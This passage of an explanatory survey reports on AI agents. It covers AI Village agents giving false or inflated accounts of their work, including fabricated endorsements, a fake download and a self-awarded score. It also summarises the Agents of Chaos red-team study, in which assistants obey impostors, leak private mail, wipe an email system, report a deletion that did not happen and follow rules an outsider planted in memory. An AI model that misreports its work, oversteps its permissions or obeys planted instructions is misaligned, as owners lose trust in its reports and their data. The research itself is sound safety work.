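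The agents erred in different directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had exaggerated freely in the earlier tests, recognised in the games week that it was making no progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro overstated some results too, but it more often underestimated how well it was doing. It was doing very well in one game but quit because the page would not scroll, although there was nothing further down to see. Tekofsky called it the Village's most honest agent so far, but noted that honesty did not always help it.

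Agents also over-report without the Village's group chat or months of accumulated notes. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a controlled test of 11 agents on tasks that researchers had made impossible to complete as asked, for example by breaking a tool or requesting an unavailable download. All 11 over-reported. The agents frequently guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source of information, then gave a confident answer without mentioning any difficulty. Several created a file themselves and passed it off as the download. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of assistants with email and command-line access, also records agents reporting tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

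### Did the agents mean to deceive?

Researchers usually define deception more narrowly than making a false statement. Smith and Chughtai (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They exclude errors, hallucinations and even statements that a model knows to be false, if it has no deceptive aim. To apply this definition, an evaluator needs evidence about why the agent wrote what it wrote. Evaluators usually look for this evidence in the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

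As of November 2025, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, the Village team had not noticed any agent state an intention to lie and then lie. Tekofsky therefore declined to call the false emails lies. The closest example she found was a line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it made up visitor numbers for the puzzle game: "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Claude gave the purpose of the numbers but did not say they were false.

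The team then searched systematically. Tekofsky reports that by February 2026 it had reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken. The two findings are compatible, because the first reflected what staff had happened to notice, and cases that occur in about one in 1,700 summaries are easy to overlook.

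That ratio does not measure how often agents lie, because many of the summaries presumably cover routine clicking and typing, with no report to falsify. The share of false reports that were deliberate could be far higher. The search can also miss cases. A summary may leave out the sentence that revealed the intention, or the agent may never have written one, since a model can produce a convenient falsehood without first describing it as one. If an agent had forgotten that its data was invented, its reasoning at the time of the report would look sincere.

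The count could also be too high because agents that intend to fabricate do not always intend to deceive, as o3's openly labelled placeholders show. Whether a case is deception depends on what the agent later told others. Smith and Chughtai consider several proposed workarounds for the difficulty of identifying deception and conclude that none seems sufficient alone.

To help determine whether the Heifer emails resulted from simple confusion, researchers could start fresh copies of Opus 4.1 with the notes it had at the time. They could ask some copies directly whether Heifer had accepted the tool and have the others write to a charity. If the first group answered that Heifer had declined while the second wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool, the model could evidently retrieve the correct information but failed to use it when writing promotional emails. That would make simple confusion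 less likely, though it would not prove intent.

The team once explicitly asked agents to deceive, in a saboteur game in March 2026. AI Digest reports that the two agents that succeeded did so only on their second try, while GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The game is evidence of what the models can do when told to deceive, but it does little to explain why others had invented endorsements when nobody asked them to.

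Intent makes little immediate difference to the person who receives a false report. A charity that adopted the benefits tool because Heifer was supposedly using it would have been misled whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The user has to check the agent's work in either case, so even an unintended falsehood counts against the agent's reliability.

Intent matters more for the remedy. Labels on invented data and links to original documents should help a confused agent. An agent trying to mislead might falsify those too, so someone else would have to check them.

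### What the transcripts can settle

Since June 2026, outside researchers have been able to apply for access to the Village's records. The records include about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 notes that agents wrote for themselves, and 1.14 million computer actions with screenshots. AI Digest advises users to treat an agent's account of events as a claim and check it against the screenshots. It also keeps a dated list of changes to the scaffold, so that users don't mistake the effects of a new prompt for a change in a model's character.

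When Binksmith announced the release, he hoped someone would find out, among other things, which agents over-report the most. A researcher could draw a random sample of messages in which agents claim to have finished something, and check each against the screen at the time. This would give a rate of false claims for each model, which the examples so far cannot. Intent would be harder to judge because the release leaves out the exact prompts, though the team may share them with vetted researchers.

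From July to November 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the goal of building relationships with agents outside the Village, and it tracked its progress by awarding itself points. It reported seven technical comments on GitHub and a reply from a project's maintainer. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that nothing had been posted. DeepSeek's self-awarded score then fell from 98 to about 30, according to AI Digest's profile.

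The Stochastic Parrot's *An AI Agent's Outreach Score Went From 35 to 98* (2026), an article on a machine-run site, gives a more dramatic version, in which the rise happened in a single afternoon, on 17 September. The Village's profile confirms the 98 and the later fall, but not the rise from 35 or its date. The two accounts also differ about the agent's comments. The article describes links to three comments in the agent's logs, all of which now lead to missing pages, so some comments may have been posted and later disappeared. Because AI models wrote both accounts, the logs would be the best place to check.

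DeepSeek made other false reports that year. It announced a streak of seven results in a graph-theory project, but the streak turned out to be based on the wrong script. It also admitted that some experiments it had reported as "executed" for Kimi K2.6 were simulations. Other agents usually found its errors by auditing the work, and DeepSeek then corrected them candidly. The audits worked, unlike the earlier discussion of the mailing list, because the auditors checked GitHub or reran the script instead of asking in the chat.

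DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, and the agents that caught its errors, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, were newer. This fits the warning in the dataset's notes that older models misreport more, but nobody has yet published comparable rates for the Village's newest agents. The office tests of December 2026 give reason for caution, because agents in them still reported most of their flawed work as done.

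## Agents of Chaos: assistants that answer to several people

The agents in the AI Village get their goals from one small team. An assistant with its own email address and a place in a group chat receives requests from its owner, the owner's colleagues, strangers and other agents, and has to decide which to carry out. *Agents of Chaos*, first published in February 2026, describes what six such assistants did when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with them and trying to break them. The lab that ran the study had planned a "fun weekend experiment", according to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*.

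### The set-up

The researchers used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to chat apps, tools, a scheduler and lasting memory. Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* explains that an OpenClaw agent keeps running even when no one is talking to it. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a command line, and used email and the group-chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a different server.

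OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory, personality and operating instructions in text files, and the agent can rewrite all of them. Anyone who gets an agent to change these files can therefore change how it behaves in later conversations.

Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its permissions. Chris Wendler owned Ash, and a lab member named Andy owned Doug and Mira. Everyone else was a non-owner, whatever name they gave.

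OpenClaw prompted the agents every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and they could schedule tasks for themselves, but they rarely used either feature to pursue a goal and usually asked people for detailed instructions. When the researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering messages it had already answered. It took several days of revisions to find a rule that worked, which was to reply only to unread email.

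### Whose instructions counted

Doug and Mira listed files, ran commands and transferred data for people who had no authority over them, as long as the request did not look harmful. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the text of nine of them. When a researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

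Ash refused someone impersonating Wendler in one conversation, but obeyed the same impostor in a new conversation, where it had no record of the earlier refusal. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

The company that supplies the model can also override the assistant's owner. Quinn's replies broke off with an "unknown error" when researchers asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in language models. "Agents of Chaos" attributes this to the service run by Moonshot, the model's supplier. An owner who saw only the error message could easily mistake a restriction for a technical fault.

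The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. *Agents of Chaos* attributes this to their lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each.

### What the agents disclosed

To test privacy, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner and put invented personal details in the owner's mailbox. Jarvis refused to tell a non-owner the owner's social security number, but later gave a non-owner the full, unredacted email containing that number and the owner's bank account number. It also released a letter about the owner's health and a relationship he had not told his parents about.

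The refusal shows that Jarvis could recognise a social security number as sensitive, but Jarvis did not apply the same caution to a document containing one. It also never established whether the person asking had any right to access the mailbox.

### The deleted email

Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author, asked Ash to keep secret a made-up password in an email. Ash agreed, within limits. It then wrote on a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed to everyone there that a secret existed. Shapira asked it to delete the email.

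Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested some partial solutions. When Shapira kept pressing, it looked for others and found that it could reset the entire email set-up on its machine. It called this the "nuclear" option and asked her twice whether to go ahead. She approved both times. Ash then wiped the set-up and reported "Email account RESET completed".

The email was still on the provider's servers, where Wendler found it by opening the mailbox in a browser. Ash had removed only the email program on its own machine, so it could no longer read or send email. Wendler wrote "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall the software by hand. When he asked for a public summary of the previous day, Ash posted an account that included the line "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social site for agents.

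Asking for confirmation before a drastic step is normally good practice, but Ash asked the wrong person. Only Wendler could agree to lose his assistant's email, though Shapira could decide what happened to her secret. Ash could have taken a much smaller step, such as telling Shapira that it was unable to delete the message or, as the researchers point out, asking her to change the password.

Ash made the false report because it checked whether the reset command had worked, not whether the message it was asked to remove was gone from the online mailbox. A grading script that searched only Ash's machine for the email could have made the same mistake and passed the run.

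Ash also overreacted when it had done something wrong. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash first offered to remove his name, a proportionate remedy. When he rejected this and later offers, Ash erased all the researchers' names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other people. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it could not mute the conversation and kept replying. It did refuse to delete its whole memory file. After more than an hour, Wendler told Ash it could stay, and it immediately agreed.

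The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easy to pressure, though they did not test this. They also rate the agents on a six-level scale of autonomy. An agent at level 3 recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. The OpenClaw agents could take level 4 actions, such as installing software and rewriting their own configuration, but had only a level 2 understanding.

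### Tasks that never finished

When a non-owner asked Ash to keep watch on a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When someone asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Ash had handled a simpler request well, checking for changed files for about three minutes and stopping once nothing had changed.

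Doug and Mira each kept a growing record of their conversations with a non-owner and didn't tell Andy that these records were using up his storage. The non-owner's messages later overloaded their email server, and it stopped working.

In another test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* repeated both figures. The later version of the paper reports that the exchange lasted about one hour, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. Even the original token count is only about as much text as a short novel, so this exchange was not very expensive. The scripts are more worrying because they had no stopping condition.

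### One agent changes another's mind

Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy reminded the agents to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel and read each other's.

Shapira had asked Doug for the same thing, and Doug told Mira that the request was not reasonable. Doug thought Shapira was gradually learning how their file systems were arranged. Mira said it had trusted her because they had been discussing research. It asked Andy whether it should be more like Doug, then conceded that it had become comfortable with "just this small thing" and said it would stop complying with such requests from her.

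Either agent would have found the pattern harder to spot alone, and nobody had told them to compare observations. But the researchers could not find the new rule in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again in a later session. Andy, having read Mira's promise, would reasonably have expected it to refuse. The researchers could have tested whether Mira would comply by sending the same request after its session had ended.

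The researchers also ask whether agents should be able to change each other's policies, at least without telling their owners. Doug's warning was accurate, but agents can spread false warnings the same way. After the two weeks, Shapira posed as Wendler and gave Ash a fabricated accusation against a named person. Ash emailed it to its contacts, and within minutes some of them wrote to Shapira about it.

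An outsider had planted rules in Ash's memory. Following them, Ash removed people from the Discord server, including Shapira, and emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down. Ash then sent Jarvis a link to the rules without being asked. This gave the outsider a possible way to influence Jarvis as well, though the study does not describe Jarvis obeying the rules.

The agents also shared more useful knowledge. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and Andy's agents worked together to set this up on Mira's machine. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira had no browser and the website blocked the download. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address on the same site, which worked.

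### The attempts that failed

Five of the study's tests did not produce the failure the researchers were looking for, including the one in which Doug warned Mira. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even after Shapira explained that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away the contents of a mailbox, would not alter a bank account number in a stored message, despite repeated attempts to persuade it. Another agent refused to send other agents a malicious announcement. It also resisted more than 14 variations of an attempt to convince it that its safety rules no longer applied.

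In the remaining test, Doug and Mira received an email from someone who claimed to be Andy and said that a thief had taken over his accounts. They rightly rejected it, but checked by asking Andy's Discord account, which a real thief would have controlled. Their agreement added little, as with the AI Village's mailing list, because both relied on that same account. They also rejected every other proof of identity the sender offered, so a genuine owner who had lost his accounts could not have convinced them.

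### Why the cases give no rate

Like the events in the AI Village, these cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often. The researchers did not record all unsuccessful attempts, and several failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

Repeated attempts make a single success hard to interpret. If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. That is about 18% if *p* is 1%, 64% if *p* is 5%, and almost 100% if *p* is 50%. One success would be unsurprising in any of these cases, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to an owner. The real attempts were also not independent, because the researchers learned from each refusal.

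In the study's first version, Ash "readily complied" with the planted rules. According to the later version, Ash refused about half the time, and the outsider reworded the rules after each refusal until Ash had complied with all of them. Both versions support the conclusion that an outsider can take control of Ash in this way, but the first version's short summary omits that it took some persistence.

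*ClawSafety*, a benchmark published in April 2026, draws the same distinction. It credits *Agents of Chaos* with finding types of failure and uses controlled conditions to measure how often they occur.

### Was the test fair?

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, objected in a post on the OpenClaw website that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and given the agents broad command-line access without sandboxing, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He wrote that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its tools. He advised groups to use separate agents and credentials and to turn on sandboxing.

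He is right about the settings. In the later version of the study, the researchers acknowledge that they departed from the defaults and did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call the result a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. The first version had no such acknowledgement. They reply that they meant the study as an early warning about the risks of giving agents this much autonomy, not as a criticism of an unfinished product.

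Separate agents would have prevented some of the failures, since strangers could no longer give Doug and Mira orders over Discord. But anyone who knew an assistant's address could still email it, and an agent could still falsely report that it had deleted a message. Sandboxing would limit the damage, but an agent allowed to read its owner's email could still send it to the wrong person.

Another objection is that the researchers deliberately provoked the agents. The researchers answer that agents in public use will inevitably meet people who do the same. Some of the failures also didn't require an attacker, such as the repeated replies to old emails and the post that named six people.

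The small number of agents is a more serious limitation. One agent, Ash, was involved in seven of the eleven main cases, and the researchers did not run the same tests on both models. Ash's record therefore does not show that Kimi K2.5 is less reliable than Claude Opus 4.6, which also followed strangers' instructions.

Both models and OpenClaw have changed since the study. Steinberger reports that the project has fixed faults in authentication, approvals and sandboxing, and that it had published 535 security advisories by 30 April 2026. The researchers expect better engineering to solve some of the problems but consider others fundamental. They argue that a model cannot reliably tell which text has authority, because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same prompt.

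### Rules for an agent with several users

Later work tries to make authority explicit. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a level of authority, private information and a measure of how well an outcome serves them. The agent balances the users' interests using weights set in advance, subject to two strict rules. It cannot fulfil a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it cannot reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

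In the case of the deleted email, the first rule would have forbidden the reset if the policy treated Wendler's need for working email as a standing request. Pressure from Shapira would not have changed this, because the rule applies before any interests are weighed. The second rule would have kept Jarvis from releasing its owner's messages. Neither rule would have corrected Ash's false report.

The rules also have to stay in force when someone tries to change them. In *Harness-MU* (2026), the scaffold stores each user's authority in a profile that cannot be altered, and assembles a separate view of the context for each user. The OpenClaw agents, by contrast, could rewrite the files that specified whom they should obey.

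Such rules are useful only if the agent knows who is speaking. For Discord, *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so it can recognise the owner in any conversation. The paper cautions that this is harder for an agent that works across many services, some of which have no reliable way to identify people.

A test of these safeguards should also check that the agent still helps people who are entitled to help, since an agent that refused everyone would never obey an impostor. *DUMA-Bench* (September 2026) does this. In two of its customer-support tasks, the caller wants a refund or an account change but hasn't proved they are entitled to it. In a third, a genuine customer completes the identity check and asks for a refund, which the agent should grant.

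## One agent or several: controlled comparisons

Doug's warning led Mira to promise to stop obeying a stranger. In the AI Village, four agents lost days of work because of the invented contact list. Agents can evidently both correct and mislead each other. To find out whether a team is more reliable than one agent, researchers have to give both the same job.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

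A fair comparison uses the same model, the same tools and the same total budget. The budget is the hardest to match. If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, they call the model ten times, while a single agent calls it once. The team might do better only because it had more attempts.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with published results from 14 pairings of a model and a test. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. Taking the most common of the five agents' first answers, before any debate, gave 74.7%, so the extra attempts raised accuracy and the debate then lowered it by about three points.

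Agents in a debate also use tokens to read each other's answers. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and the answer makes up a share *r* of the tokens in one attempt, the debate uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question (*r* = 1/2), that is 20 attempts, so a fair test compares the debate with a vote among 20 separate attempts.

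No experiment can equalise thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of attempts and tool use at once. Under PACE, researchers therefore choose which resources to match. To credit a team with a gain, they must compare it with an alternative that used at least as much of those resources. They can rule out a gain if an alternative did as well without using more. In the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons that also had a baseline with several attempts. The advantage disappeared against that stronger baseline in 53 of them.

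Voting is less useful for open-ended work, because several attempts at building a website, for example, won't produce a majority answer. For such work, PACE recommends a baseline in which the model reads several finished attempts in one further call and picks one or combines them. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every attempt, and such mistakes were common in the office tests of December 2026.

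### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) examines why teams often do little better than single agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. Human annotators applied the types consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that labelled trajectories reached 0.77 against the human labels.

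| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

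Many of these failures don't require a second agent. An agent working alone can repeat a step, stop too early, or act against its own reasoning. Excluding that last type reduces the middle category to about 19% of failures. The percentages are shares of all failures, and the taxonomy has no single-agent control, so it doesn't show whether working in a team makes any of these mistakes more frequent.

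Studying how a team of agents fails can help repair it. ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, could approve a chess program because the code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess. Clearer roles raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The model stayed the same, so its ability was not the only limit on the team's performance.

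*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed trajectories into broad categories and 26 finer types. A random sample of 50 contained every broad category but only about 81% of the finer types. Sycophancy, which Tekofsky blamed for the spread of the contact list, was among the rarest types. A team of agents could therefore pass a few dozen test runs without showing this problem.

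### Where teams gained and where they lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs. In decentralised teams, the agents debate with each other. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. Hybrid teams also have a coordinator, but the other agents send some messages directly to each other. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The revised version covers 260, with nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

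| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
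| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The gains and losses nearly cancel out, with an average change of −0.3%. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each combination ran only 20 tasks there.

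The trajectories help explain the extremes. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while others read company filings or studied a company's operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings.

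Kim and colleagues report matching the reasoning tokens used by teams and single agents, at about 4,800 per attempt, but the teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns. Centralised teams had about the same average success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens overall. Under PACE's rule, the teams' losses still count, because the single agent did better with less computation. The extra tokens may explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis.

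Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark. However, its statistical support is weaker than this suggests, because the regression term for the effect was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks. Debate also helped slightly on Workbench, where single agents score well above the threshold. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

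### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues measured how much errors grew in two ways. One divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, which gives roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The other uses the tokens in each trajectory to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By that measure, errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents, 7.8-fold with decentralised teams, 5.1-fold with hybrid teams and 4.4-fold with centralised teams.

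Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, compared with an average of 53% for the single agent, so the 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The teams did badly partly because the scaffold joined their agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing filtered out one agent's mistakes.

A coordinator helped most with errors in which an agent overlooked something already established. The rate of these errors was 8.3% with a coordinator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Teams also made errors that a lone agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message or claiming a task that another agent was doing. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

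### The Village's solo runs and games contest

Tekofsky reports that when the Village's staff gave a few of its goals to one agent working alone, that agent typically did about as well as the whole group, which had grown to 11 agents by early 2026. If she is right, the group used far more computing for little gain. But she gives no scores, and the Village's goals are hard to score.

The games contest of August 2025 shows how a group can help, because agents scored higher when they copied another agent's choice of game. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information about the right answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. In the contest, the agents had tried different games, so each had evidence that the others lacked. The contact list spread through the same chat, but o3's message contained no evidence.

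Copying also spoiled the contest as a test of the agents. A high score might reflect a model's skill or a colleague's tip.

### Hundreds of agents on one browser, 50 in Minecraft

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Fortune (2026) reported that they did this without human intervention.

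Cursor first gave all agents equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock while editing. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed those tasks without coordinating with each other. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

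Lin writes that single agents are slow on complex projects but reports no attempt to build the browser with one agent, or with a small team using the same number of tokens. A large team can save time by working in parallel. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the large team also produced a better browser, and the number of lines of code is a poor measure of how well the browser works.

*Agents in Games*, published by the start-up investor Y Combinator in October 2026, describes 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol in the survival game Minecraft. The agents had three hours to pursue one goal, "Build a thriving civilization." Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree near their starting point. Ada, the first agent in the directory, became their leader. The agents sent about 5,900 messages and set up permits and a ledger for rationing food.

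The Minecraft agents died 34 times, with 22 of those deaths during the first night. An agent that died lost only the items it was carrying, but the survivors and the revived agents became steadily more cautious. After the third night, their leader, Ada, told the others to stop distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until they received a short task. Having a leader did not prevent the caution, although Lin blamed the caution of Cursor's agents on the lack of a hierarchy.

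The agents may have persuaded each other to stay indoors, but a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent might also do so after dying once. Food could also be a factor, since 50 agents need far more of it than the land near one starting point may provide. Y Combinator could separate these explanations by running one agent alone, and then 50 agents that share the land but cannot send messages.

### Comparisons from 2026

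Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. They start from a result in information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), meaning that the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*. Real models miss information in long or cluttered contexts, so a team that divides up the reading can still do better.

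With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. Teams scored higher only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Equal budgets were hard to enforce because Gemini 2.5 models working alone produced much less visible reasoning than their budget allowed, while teams produced more by calling the model several times.

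Those tests used older models to answer questions, but a test of a newer model on longer work suggests the same conclusion. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on planning eight electricity systems, once as a single agent and once as a team. All 16 runs produced an acceptable plan. The single agent's and the team's plans cost the same for five systems, and the team's were slightly more expensive for New York, Mexico and South Africa. With only one pair of runs per system, such small differences could be due to chance.

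Agents still struggle to divide closely connected work. *CooperBench* (January 2026) compared one agent adding two features to a program with two agents adding one each. Two agents did worse than one with every model. Success also fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *CLASHarness* (October 2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents using computers, suggests that shared work remains hard for newer models. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 28.7%. Without a solo run of the same tasks, though, that figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the other agents.

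*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for teams. Agents had to rebuild 200 programs, each from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not see. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers chose not to match budgets, so a single agent given several attempts might have done as well.

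Most of the benefit came from planning. When the lead agent sent workers to explore the program's behaviour and then wrote the code itself, the team did as well as one that shared out every stage, at half the cost. This fits the older finding that teams help when the work divides into separate investigations. With the cheaper, smaller model Luna as planner, a Sol lead kept 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of the added cost, but when Luna workers wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

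The 45% threshold seems less well supported, because it implies that teams should help most where a single agent struggles, but Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on the easier tasks. Their study does not test the threshold directly, though, because it used unequal budgets and different scoring.

A coordinator's value also depends on what it does. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, all work passed through the coordinator, which could check it. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), which covers 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents, reports that merely naming one agent coordinator did not reliably improve success or make the others send their messages through it. Shared files had a clearer effect, with eight agents producing about 42% fewer tokens on work that otherwise needed many messages.

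In the same study, teams with the same model and settings could coordinate quite differently from one run to the next, especially when the task left the agents free to organise themselves. Most of the comparisons between teams and single agents report only average success. A team could match a single agent's average and still be less predictable, and researchers would need to run both many times on the same task to find out.

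## Open-world evaluations: publishing an app and running a shop

Repeating a task many times is practical when each attempt takes minutes and costs a few dollars. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a single attempt to publish an iPhone app, which took ten days and cost about $1,000. They call this kind of test an open-world evaluation, in which evaluators give an agent one or a few long real-world tasks and judge its performance mainly by reading what it did.

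### Five loose criteria

In this scheme, an evaluation is more open-world if it involves live users, services or platforms, and if the task would take a person days or weeks. It should consist of one task or a few. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators draw conclusions more from a close reading of the logs than from an average score.

No single criterion decides whether a project counts as an open-world evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues include the AI Village. They also include a project in which a team of Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sealed test environment, but the project qualifies because it was one long task whose result people examined in detail. Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser involved real software,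 but its purpose was to fix the flaws. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work only if someone systematically documented the agents' part in it.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate ability because any task specified precisely enough to score automatically can also be used to train models. Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also used for training. Even if the test tasks stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them, so a model's score can rise without the model getting much better at the work being tested. The essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, adds that many software fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

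Benchmarks can also understate an agent's ability. A CAPTCHA or a rate limit may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the task, and people can't step in by hand across hundreds of tasks. The C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on every task in a benchmark. An average over many cheap attempts doesn't show what an agent could do with a large budget and some help.

Open-world evaluations aim to find that upper limit of capability, since what agents can do only under good conditions now may soon be common. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a successful run is much weaker evidence of reliability than of capability.

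### Publishing an app

Publishing the app was the first experiment of CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, the scaffold used in *Agents of Chaos*. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

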